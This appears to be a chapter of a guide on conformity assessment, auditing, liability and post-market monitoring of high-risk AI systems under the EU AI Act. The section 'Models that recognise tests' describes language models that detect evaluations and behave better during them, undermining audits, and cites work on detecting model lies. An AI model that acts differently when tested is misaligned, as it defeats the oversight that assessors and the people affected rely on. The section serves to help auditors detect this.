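If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

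(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, that would take a person 2,500 hours.

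If one trial fails, the provider needs about 47,000 trials in total, rather than 30,000, to support the same claim. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. An assessor should ask whether the provider fixed the number of trials in advance, because a provider that restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a run with no failures.

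The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the provider makes 30,000 recordings with 300 actors, and the system tends to misunderstand particular voices, the recordings provide much less information than 30,000 independent trials would. Results from clear studio recordings would also be a poor guide to how the system handles a call from someone panicking beside a motorway.

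### What a sample of 400 applicants can show

Fairness tests have the same difficulty even when the events are far more common. If a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%. Their ratio is 0.75, below the rule of thumb of 0.8.

Another 400 applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio. Statisticians usually estimate this uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is:

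√(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200) ≈ 0.138

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or from about 0.57 to 0.98 when converted back to ordinary ratios. It includes values on both sides of 0.8, so we can't tell from this sample whether the true ratio is at least 0.8. If the tool had selected four more women, the sample ratio would have been exactly 0.8. The interval narrowly excludes 1, so there is some evidence that the tool selects women less often than men.

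Collecting more data narrows the interval slowly. With 2,000 women and 2,000 men and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.69 to 0.82, which still includes 0.8. The provider would need roughly 3,500 people in each group before the whole interval fell below 0.8. Few employers have that many applicants for one type of job, and there may never be enough applicants from smaller groups, such as women over 60.

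Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 compare selection rates between groups. Anyone reading one should check the number of applicants as well as the ratio, because a ratio based on few applicants is less reliable. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. If a tool selects men more often, the men in the sample may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may have penalised career breaks. An assessor has to look at the data and the design to find out which.

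### What an audit of the company adds

Tests alone are rarely enough, because serious failures can be too rare to measure and groups can be too small to compare reliably. Test results also apply only to the version tested, and many providers release a new one within weeks. Assessors therefore also examine whether the provider can be relied on to find and correct faults.

Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to state how often it tests. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes draft EN 18286 as translating this article into controls that organisations can implement and audit. To check such a control, an auditor might choose a past update to the hiring tool and ask who assessed the risks, which tests the staff ran, what they did about bad results and who approved the release.

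Checking whether staff followed a procedure takes far fewer cases than testing for rare failures. If staff skipped the fairness test for one update in ten, a random sample of 20 updates would have about an 88% chance of including at least one that wasn't tested. The auditor should choose the sample, because a provider asked for examples will naturally offer its best ones.

If the paperwork is in order, an auditor can conclude that the company will probably notice a problem, but not that it will respond well. For example, the company may record a high error rate and accept it.

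### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each to evidence. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail have long written safety cases. The AI Act does not require one, but it does require technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. A provider could organise that documentation as a safety case.

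Here is a short example for an AI system that detects falls in a care home.

Main claim: a resident who falls in their room gets help within ten minutes.

1. The system detects the fall. Evidence: it detected all 300 staged falls in a test, so the miss rate is probably below 1%.
2. The alarm reaches a carer. Evidence: three months of alarm records from ten homes.
3. The carer arrives in time. Evidence: unannounced drills on day and night shifts.

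The argument is that the resident gets help if the system detects the fall, the alarm arrives and the carer responds in time. This relies on the assumption that staged falls resemble real ones.

A reviewer can now question each step. Suppose healthy thirty-year-olds staged the falls by dropping onto a mat. A frail resident may instead slide slowly from a chair, and the system may not recognise that as a fall. The 300 results are still correct, but they do not support the first claim for this kind of fall. The provider can collect recordings of real falls, or limit the claim to falls from standing height and tell care homes about the limit.

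*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the parts of such arguments. Some claims are direct statements that a system is safe, while others hold only under stated constraints, like the narrower claim about falls. Evidence can come from testing, comparison with other systems, expert judgement or an explanation of how the model works internally. The care home drills are a form of testing, even though they don't involve an AI system.

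The main danger with a safety case is that the provider writes it and looks for evidence that supports it. A neat diagram can make a weak argument look finished. It helps to have someone outside the team look for flaws in the argument, and to record the objections and answers. Even a one-sided safety case gives critics a specific claim to challenge, which a 400-page file may not.

### Outputs, internals and company records

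The evidence in a safety case can only be as good as what the assessor gets to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out levels of access that later work has largely adopted. For the hiring tool, they would mean:

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends applications and sees the rankings | How often the tool errs, and whether it ranks similar men and women differently |
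| Grey-box | Also sees some internal values, such as probabilities | Whether the tool is nearly guessing |
| White-box | Full access to the model, including its parameters and the ability to retrain it | Which internal features influence the ranking, and hidden weaknesses that ordinary inputs rarely trigger |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Whether past hiring decisions taught the tool a bias, and what the company knew about it |

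Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, and an assessor can have it without seeing the inside of the model.

Casper and colleagues argued that outputs alone are a weak basis for an audit. An assessor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss a failure that depends on an unusual phrase. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning. The emotion recognition study shows a milder form of the problem, because an assessor who saw only the chosen emotions would have missed the low confidence.

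Developers have reasons to resist deeper access, including the need to protect trade secrets and personal data and the risk that someone copies the model. Google argued in its 2021 lobbying on the draft AI Act that methods such as checking inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and proposed ways to reduce the risks of deeper access. An assessor could, for example, run analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement.

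*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests should be the minimum for any audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the system itself and work for any type of model. Documents can be out of date, and an analysis of a model's internals can be hard to interpret. But if the hiring tool ranks an application differently after the assessor changes only the name, the assessor can see the fault without knowing how the model works.

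Assessors' access depends largely on their position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that query limits may prevent outsiders who can use only the released product from collecting enough results for statistical significance. For example, an assessor limited to 500 trials a day would need two months to run 30,000. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), deeper access at companies developing the most capable models still depends on those companies' goodwill.

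Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when deeper access is worth the trouble. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. The best mix depended on the task:

- To estimate the gap between two groups in a model's predictions, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access.
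- To detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models, it was crucial to see at least one internal layer. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not met in training.

These results suggest that if the provider of the hiring tool refuses to open its model, the assessor could negotiate for many more test queries instead and still measure fairness well. More queries would be a poor substitute for access if the assessor suspects manipulation. The evidence is limited because the first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained for the purpose, and the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real assessors often lack.

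Under the AI Act, a notified body receives the technical documentation and can examine the training data, which gives it better initial access to records than most outside researchers have. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request. Examining records before the model fits the findings of Goyal and colleagues fairly well for fairness, but it suits manipulation badly because the assessor has to justify the request before seeing the evidence that would most clearly support it.

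### Models that recognise tests

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. AI providers could do something similar. Casper and colleagues warned that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

A language model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test questions often look artificial, with tidy stories, invented company names and a dilemma introduced almost immediately. Researchers call a model "eval-aware" if it detects such signs, and Goyal and colleagues cite this as one reason to worry about manipulated audits. The problem mainly concerns systems built on general-purpose language models, which are trained on a lot of text about AI testing. A simple tool that scores applicants from a table of numbers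 is unlikely to recognise a test.

The calculation for rare failures is unreliable if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the trials no longer resemble real use. A model that fails in 1 of every 1,000 real cases, ten times the permitted rate, would fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials it did not recognise as tests, and the assessor would almost certainly notice. But if it recognises 95% of the trials and never fails in those, the expected number of failures drops to 1.5, and the model has a 22% chance of passing with no failures at all. If it recognises 99%, that chance rises to 74%. Running more trials of the same kind gives the assessor false confidence.

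The claim that black-box results faithfully reflect behaviour in practice therefore needs a condition, which is that the model treats a test like any other input. Assessors can look for signs that it does not:

- They can build tests from real cases, with personal details removed, and compare the results with those from artificial ones.
- They can compare test results with the logs that high-risk systems must keep once they are in use.
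- They can read the model's written reasoning, where it produces any, for remarks about being tested. The absence of such remarks proves little.
- They can check the training data for copies of the test questions.

A large difference between results on artificial and real cases does not prove that the model recognised the tests, since the real cases may be harder. But a notified body could cite the difference as a good argument for the reasoned request it must make before examining the model itself.

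## Signing the declaration or certificate, and who is liable afterwards

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system takes responsibility for its conformity by drawing up and signing a declaration of conformity before the system goes on sale or into service. Collecting test reports and audits as evidence does not make anyone responsible for conformity. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, a notified body issues a certificate before the provider signs. These documents establish who must answer to the authorities, but they do much less to determine who compensates a person the system later harms.

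### The provider's declaration

By drawing up the declaration, the provider "shall assume responsibility for compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems, in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47*. Annex V, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, lists the contents:

- the system's name, type and any other reference needed to identify it;
- the provider's name and address;
- a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility;
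- a statement that the system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU law that requires a declaration;
- a statement that it complies with EU data protection law, if it processes personal data;
- the standards or common specifications the provider used;
- the notified body, the procedure and the certificate, if there was an outside assessment;
- the place, date and signature, with the signatory's name and function.

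The provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", even when a notified body has approved the system. If an authority later finds a fault, the provider cannot defend itself by saying the notified body missed it too.

The declaration doesn't include error rates or describe the remaining risks, so a recruitment tool that barely met its accuracy threshold has the same declaration as one that met it easily. The data protection statement also commits the provider to more than it may appear to, because an employer can break data protection law by feeding the tool unlawfully collected data without the provider's knowledge.

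The signatory normally signs for the company, and Annex V does not make that person liable for the company's fines. However, national law on fraud or directors' duties might apply to someone who signs a declaration they know is false.

### The notified body's certificate

A certificate records the notified body's conclusion that a particular system met the requirements when the body examined it. It identifies the provider and the system, and lists any conditions for the certificate's validity. A buyer should read those conditions, since a certificate might apply only to cameras above a certain resolution.

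Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to four years for the uses in Annex III, such as face identification, and five years for products in Annex I. The certifying body can extend a certificate only after a reassessment. A provider that disagrees with a decision must be able to appeal, but the article gives no such right to people the system affects.

The conformity assessment body is responsible for the quality of its own assessment and fully responsible for any work it subcontracts. The provider remains responsible for the system.

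In emergencies, a system can lawfully be used without a declaration or certificate. A market surveillance authority may allow this for a limited period, for example to protect life or public security, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In the most urgent cases, the police can start using a system and request permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

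### The CE marking, the register and the archive

After signing the declaration, the provider adds the CE marking. For software supplied online, this can be a digital mark in the interface. The marking is the provider's public claim that the system meets every EU law that requires the marking. It is not a sign of official approval or good quality, though many buyers take it for one.

If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. A recruitment tool assessed under internal control has no number, so an employer can see that no notified body took part in the AI Act assessment.

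Providers of most Annex III systems must also enter them in an EU database, with a copy of the declaration, the instructions for use and a scan of any certificate. Police and migration systems go into a restricted section, where the entry includes neither the certificate nor the declaration. Public authorities register their use of a system but private employers do not, so a rejected job applicant could find a recruitment tool's declaration only if she already knew which tool the employer had used.

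| Document or mark | Who is responsible for it | What it commits them to | What a reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | Provider | Responsibility for the system's compliance | Error rates and remaining risks |
| Certificate | Notified body | Its conclusion about the system it examined | Whether the version in use is the same |
| CE marking | Provider | A public claim of conformity | How thorough the assessment was |
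| Database entry | Provider | Information that is correct and up to date | Which private companies use the system |

The provider must keep the declaration, the technical documentation, the quality management records and the notified body's decisions for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt before then, national rules determine how the records stay available. The system's automatic logs have a minimum retention period of six months, unless other laws set a different one.

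### Fines for missing or false documents

Article 16 of the Act lists the provider's duties, including the assessment, declaration, CE marking, registration and records. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider that breaches any of these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher, for giving a notified body or an authority false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

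| Provider | Maximum for a missing or false declaration | Maximum for misleading an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |
| Small company, turnover €4 million | €120,000 | €40,000 |

Misleading an assessor carries a lower maximum fine than leaving off the CE marking. However, a provider that hides a fault from its assessor has usually also sold a system that does not meet the requirements, and an authority can fine it for that as well.

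Notified bodies face the higher maximum if they breach the rules on independence and competence, most of the rules on subcontracting, or their duty to follow the prescribed procedure. This list of breaches omits their duty to tell other bodies when they refuse a certificate. The Act's general clause on penalties does not cover that duty either, because it applies to "operators", a term that excludes notified bodies. A body that failed to report a refusal could still have its designation restricted.

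None of this money goes to the people harmed. The fines can help them only indirectly. Authorities must consider what the provider did to mitigate the harm when they set a fine, so a provider that helps its victims quickly may pay less. Fines for high-risk systems will also have little practical effect until the duties they enforce begin to apply in December 2027.

### Compensation under the new product liability rules

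People who want compensation have to claim it under liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it is sold alone or built into something else. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

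Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If a faulty AI model makes a device dangerous, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the device maker or the model maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. The AI Act mainly requires an authorised representative to check and keep documents, so a firm that accepts the role as routine paperwork could have to compensate an injured person.

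The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

A claim might arise when an AI fall detection system in a care home misses a resident who slides from her chair at two in the morning. A carer finds her at seven, with a broken hip and hypothermia. She can't claim for the broken hip, because the fall caused it, but she can claim for what five hours on the floor added to her injuries. The directive specifically counts a protective product's failure to protect as a sign of a defect.

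A claimant first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test reports and risk records, while protecting trade secrets. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the system was defective.

Suppose the records show that the provider tested the system only on falls staged by healthy volunteers. If the system is high-risk, she may be able to demonstrate a breach of the AI Act's requirements on data or accuracy. Under the directive, the court presumes a defect if a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of such a defect. The provider can rebut both presumptions.

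A missing CE marking or database entry would probably not trigger the presumption of defect, because the rules requiring them do not protect residents from lying undetected on the floor. Until the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, claimants have to rely on breaches of other safety laws.

If the system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the resident only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This may help the resident when the system is a large neural network, because even the provider's engineers sometimes cannot explain a particular error.

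The difference in storage periods could still defeat her claim. She has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. If the provider lawfully deleted the logs after six months, it has no logs from that night to disclose. Her lawyer should ask the provider and the care home within weeks to preserve them.

### Why a certificate does not protect the provider

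A certificate can help a provider in court. It is some evidence that the system met the legal requirements, and the assessor's file may show that the provider took a known risk seriously. But the directive does not exempt certificate holders from liability.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. A fall detector could meet every applicable standard and still fail the second test, for instance if it was advertised as reliably detecting every kind of fall. The provider is not liable if complying with the law caused the defect, as when a rule prescribes a dangerous design, but merely meeting the legal minimum is not a defence.

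A third party's contribution to the damage also does not reduce the provider's liability to the victim. If a notified body carelessly approved a faulty detector, the provider owes the resident the full amount and may try to recover part of it from the body under national law. The provider cannot exclude or limit its liability to her by contract.

A certificate also describes the system at one point in time, but under the directive manufacturers can be liable for software defects that arise later. They can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect was caused by an update under their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider with a four-year certificate could therefore be liable for a security fault it failed to fix in the second year.

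Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a provider cannot rely on its notified body's ignorance of a published method that would have revealed the defect. Member states can keep existing rules that remove this defence, but can introduce new ones only for specific categories of product.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

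A rejected job applicant can recover almost nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because losing a job opportunity is not an injury and damages neither property nor data. The same is true of someone wrongly refused a loan by a credit-scoring system. The AI Act classifies the use of AI in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk because of the harm it can do.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. It would have covered claims under national law against anyone, including deployers, whose fault led an AI system to cause damage. National law would have determined which kinds of damage counted, so they could have included discrimination and financial loss. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some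 cases would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output.

The proposal would still have required claimants to establish fault, which is hard when several companies built and configured the system. Industry critics also argued that the EU should see how the AI Act and the new product liability rules worked before adding a third law.

Without it, the applicant depends on national law and existing EU rules against discrimination. Those rules shift the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. But she has to find those facts first, and in the *Meister* case of 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no general right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. A court can take into account an employer's complete refusal to give information, which gives her some leverage over the employer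 but much less over the provider that trained the tool.

### The PIP breast implants

The Product Liability Directive does not make notified bodies liable. A victim can sue one only under national law, which the directive leaves intact. The most important test of such claims involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide.

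The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. It audited PIP's quality system and examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test the implants.

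The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Many women had their implants removed. Because PIP was bankrupt, they sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, which argued that it too was a victim of the fraud and that its task had never been to inspect individual implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical device directive then in force required.

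The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the body had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients. It left national law to determine when a careless body must compensate patients, provided that national rules do not make claims practically impossible.

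| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon Commercial Court | TÜV Rheinland is liable to more than 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal | Reverses the 2013 judgment |
| January 2017 | Toulon Commercial Court | Orders provisional payments of €60 million in a further case, for about 20,000 women |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Dismisses Schmitt's claim |
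| October 2018 | French Court of Cassation | Sets aside the 2015 judgment and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | Accepts that notified bodies can be liable to patients, in a health insurer's case |
| May 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal | Finds TÜV Rheinland negligent |

Schmitt lost because the German courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV Rheinland look more closely. In 2020, the Federal Court of Justice held that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect individual patients, so a culpable breach can lead to damages under German law. This did not contradict the outcome in Schmitt's case, and the court sent the insurer's case back to a lower court to examine whether there had been a breach.

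Although their cases ended differently, both countries accept that an assessor can owe compensation to people with whom it has no contract. They differed mainly on whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless, and French courts disagreed with each other about that for years. Women from Britain and Colombia joined the French proceedings, and courts still had many individual awards to settle after the Paris judgment.

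The EU also changed its rules, and the current Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. Such visits would have made it much harder for PIP to hide its industrial silicone.

### The same fraud with an AI system

Suppose a provider obtains a certificate for a face identification system that a stadium uses to recognise banned fans. A year later the provider secretly replaces the certified model with a cheaper one that makes three times as many false matches. Guards wrongly stop a man and injure him in the struggle, leaving him unable to work. The provider goes bankrupt, and he sues the notified body.

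A German court might well reason as the Federal Court of Justice did in 2020, because the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the notified body takes part in the assessment for that purpose. But the women in the PIP case were patients who had received the device, and the injured man is a bystander. To apply that reasoning to him, the court would have to decide that the notified body's duties protect everyone the system scans. That seems reasonable, since the people scanned bear most of the risk.

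He would then have to show that the body was careless. Annex VII of the AI Act does not expressly require the body's periodic audits to be unannounced, and the body may run additional tests during an audit but does not have to. On audits, the AI Act is closer to the old medical device rules than to the current ones.

If a court followed the 2017 judgment, the notified body's liability would depend largely on whether it had warning signs. It might have received complaints from stadiums, or noticed that the provider's computing costs had halved without explanation. A provider that learns its system presents a risk must investigate immediately and inform the notified body that issued the certificate. A body that ignored such a notice would be in a much worse position than one that the provider had deceived completely.

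Some checks are also easier for software than they were for silicone. An auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the certified model and compare it with that of the model running at the stadium, which may take minutes. A provider could try to fake the result, so the auditor should copy the running model directly from the deployed system. Courts usually consider how easily a defendant could have prevented the harm, and a body that skipped such a simple check might struggle to defend itself.

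Liability is less clear when a public authority is involved. Claims against a market surveillance authority that assessed a biometric system for the police would depend on national rules on state liability. Where a notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, the amendment by the European Parliament and Council specifies who pays the body's fee but not who compensates victims of its negligence.

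### Should certifiers have to compensate victims?

The argument for holding notified bodies liable starts with the risk that the company they certified may go bankrupt. PIP's victims sued TÜV Rheinland largely because nobody else had enough money. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but it does not require providers to have any. A start-up with eight employees could sell a face identification system to a hundred venues and have no assets when the claims arrive.

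Liability would also counteract the assessor's interest in keeping its client, because an assessor that certifies too leniently might have to compensate victims. Victims also have a stronger incentive than an overworked authority to find out what the assessor did.

Notified bodies reply that their fee bears no relation to the possible damage. If a body charged €60,000 for an assessment, and one assessment in 200 led to a successful claim of €10 million, claims would cost an average of €50,000 per assessment, most of the fee. Bodies would have to raise their prices sharply or refuse unusual systems, and some might leave a market that has hardly any assessors yet.

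Assessors could also demand thousands of pages of documentation to protect themselves in court instead of running the tests most likely to find a fault. Because the requirements are often vague, a judge might call a decision negligent after an accident even if most experts would have made the same one beforehand.

These are good reasons against making certifiers liable without fault, as manufacturers are. They are weaker against liability for negligence, which a certifier can avoid by doing its work properly. A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure. With a limit of €2 million per claim, the average cost in the example would drop to €10,000 per assessment. Victims of a large failure would recover only part of their losses from the certifier, but that is better than a claim against a bankrupt provider.

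The EU could also state more precisely what a careful assessor must do. For example, it could require assessors to make unannounced checks that the deployed model matches the certified one, which would protect the public and give honest assessors a clear defence. The French litigation suggests that cases take a long time when courts have to work out the duty afterwards.

Certifier liability would not help people harmed by systems that providers assess themselves under internal control, because there is no certifier to sue. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent. A levy on providers could fund such a scheme, which could also cover injuries from self-assessed systems. But unless a member state extended the scheme beyond the directive, a rejected job applicant would still receive nothing.

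## Monitoring after approval, from updates to withdrawal

A certificate or declaration of conformity describes an AI system at the time of assessment. Many providers release a new version within weeks, and even an unchanged system can perform worse as conditions around it change. The AI Act therefore requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment after certain changes.

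### How an assessment goes out of date

Take an invented tool that marks essays in secondary-school exams. It is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and its provider assessed it under internal control. The provider built it on a language model from another company. The assessment can lose its value in several ways:

- The provider retrains the tool, or the supplier replaces the language model, and the new version makes errors that the tested one did not.
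- Pupils start to write differently, perhaps because they practise with chatbots, and their essays no longer resemble those in the test set. Engineers call this data drift.
- A university that receives the marks starts using them to select applicants, which the provider never tested.

Retraining can also reinforce old mistakes. If busy teachers approve most of the marks the tool suggests, and the provider retrains it on the approved marks, the tool can learn to repeat its own errors. Jacobs and colleagues mention that such feedback loops can make a system more biased over time, and warn that procedures designed for physical products might not detect this.

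### The monitoring plan

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs in use, and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must base this work on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. An assessor can therefore read the plan before the system goes on sale, but cannot yet see any monitoring results.

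The article does not specify how often a provider must check its system, or how far performance may fall before the provider must act. Under a good plan for the essay marker, senior examiners might re-mark 500 essays after each exam session without seeing the tool's marks. The plan would also state in advance which result would require the provider to stop the tool.

The provider needs the schools' help with this because they hold the essays and know which pupils write in a second language. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may know the least about one of the riskiest uses.

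The Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to suit the plan to their organisation, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare. Providers of systems for recruitment or education will have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the date their rules take effect.

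### Serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance that repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of outcome. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines:

| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
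| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that establishes a probable link between its system and the harm before the deadline must report immediately. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

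The provider then has to investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. To fix a dangerous error quickly, the provider can save a copy of the faulty version, notify the authority and then release the fix. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. If a company built the system on its own general-purpose model, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office.

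Incident reporting works best when the harm is sudden and visible. Suppose an AI essay marker grades pupils who write in a second language half a grade too low. This could breach discrimination law and count as a serious incident, but no individual pupil can see the pattern. If the provider's monitoring plan does not compare groups, the provider may never become aware of it, in which case the 15-day reporting period never starts.

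### Who checks that the provider is monitoring

A notified body's periodic audits also cover the provider's monitoring after release, but Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control has no such audits. The provider of the essay marker writes the monitoring plan, carries it out and judges the results, and no outside body routinely looks at any of it.

The July 2026 amendment narrowed the gap in routine outside surveillance only for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. Most stand-alone systems, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, still have no such surveillance.

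The European Commission's *Article 43* allows the Commission to move these systems from internal control to all or part of the Annex VII procedure without a new law, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Much of the evidence on how well internal control works will probably come from incident reports, which the providers write themselves. If providers overlook incidents or fail to report them, internal control will seem more effective than it is.

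### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the intended purpose. This applies even if only the current deployer will keep using the system.

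The threshold is somewhat unclear because the definition covers changes by which compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties. A cautious provider would still follow the recital, since it cannot know before testing whether a change has affected compliance.

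Article 43(4) exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The essay marker does not learn by itself, because the provider retrains it and releases a new version. Its provider can rely instead on the definition of substantial modification, which already excludes planned changes. The instructions for use must also list planned changes, so schools can find out what to expect.

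*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, notes that a provider can either assess a broad range of future changes at the start, which costs more, or assess a narrow version and risk having to repeat the assessment later.

Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. Under Annex VII, the provider must inform the notified body of any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

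### Three updates to the essay marker

The technical documentation states that the provider will retrain the tool every summer on newly marked essays. The provider will release the retrained version only if it agrees with senior examiners on at least 90% of essays, and if its agreement rates for first-language and second-language writers differ by no more than three percentage points. One pupil in five writes in a second language.

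| Version | First-language writers | Second-language writers | All pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 91% | 89% | 90.6% | 2 points |
| First retraining | 92% | 90% | 91.6% | 2 points |
| Second retraining | 94% | 89% | 93.0% | 5 points |

The first retraining stays within the plan and needs no new assessment. The second produces the best overall result but exceeds the three-point limit on the difference between groups. The provider chose that limit itself, so it can no longer say that it planned this change, even if second-language writers are no worse off than under the version it originally assessed. It should hold back the release until it has reduced the difference or assessed the system again.

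Suppose the supplier of an approved system's base language model retires it, and the provider moves to its successor. The documentation says only that "components may be updated". CERRE discusses a similar case and concludes that the need for a new assessment depends on what the initial one anticipated. Wording that would permit almost any change is little evidence that the assessment anticipated this one, and a new model can make different errors even if its average score is the same. The provider should therefore expect to do a new assessment, unless it had specified the replacement and the tests it would have to pass.

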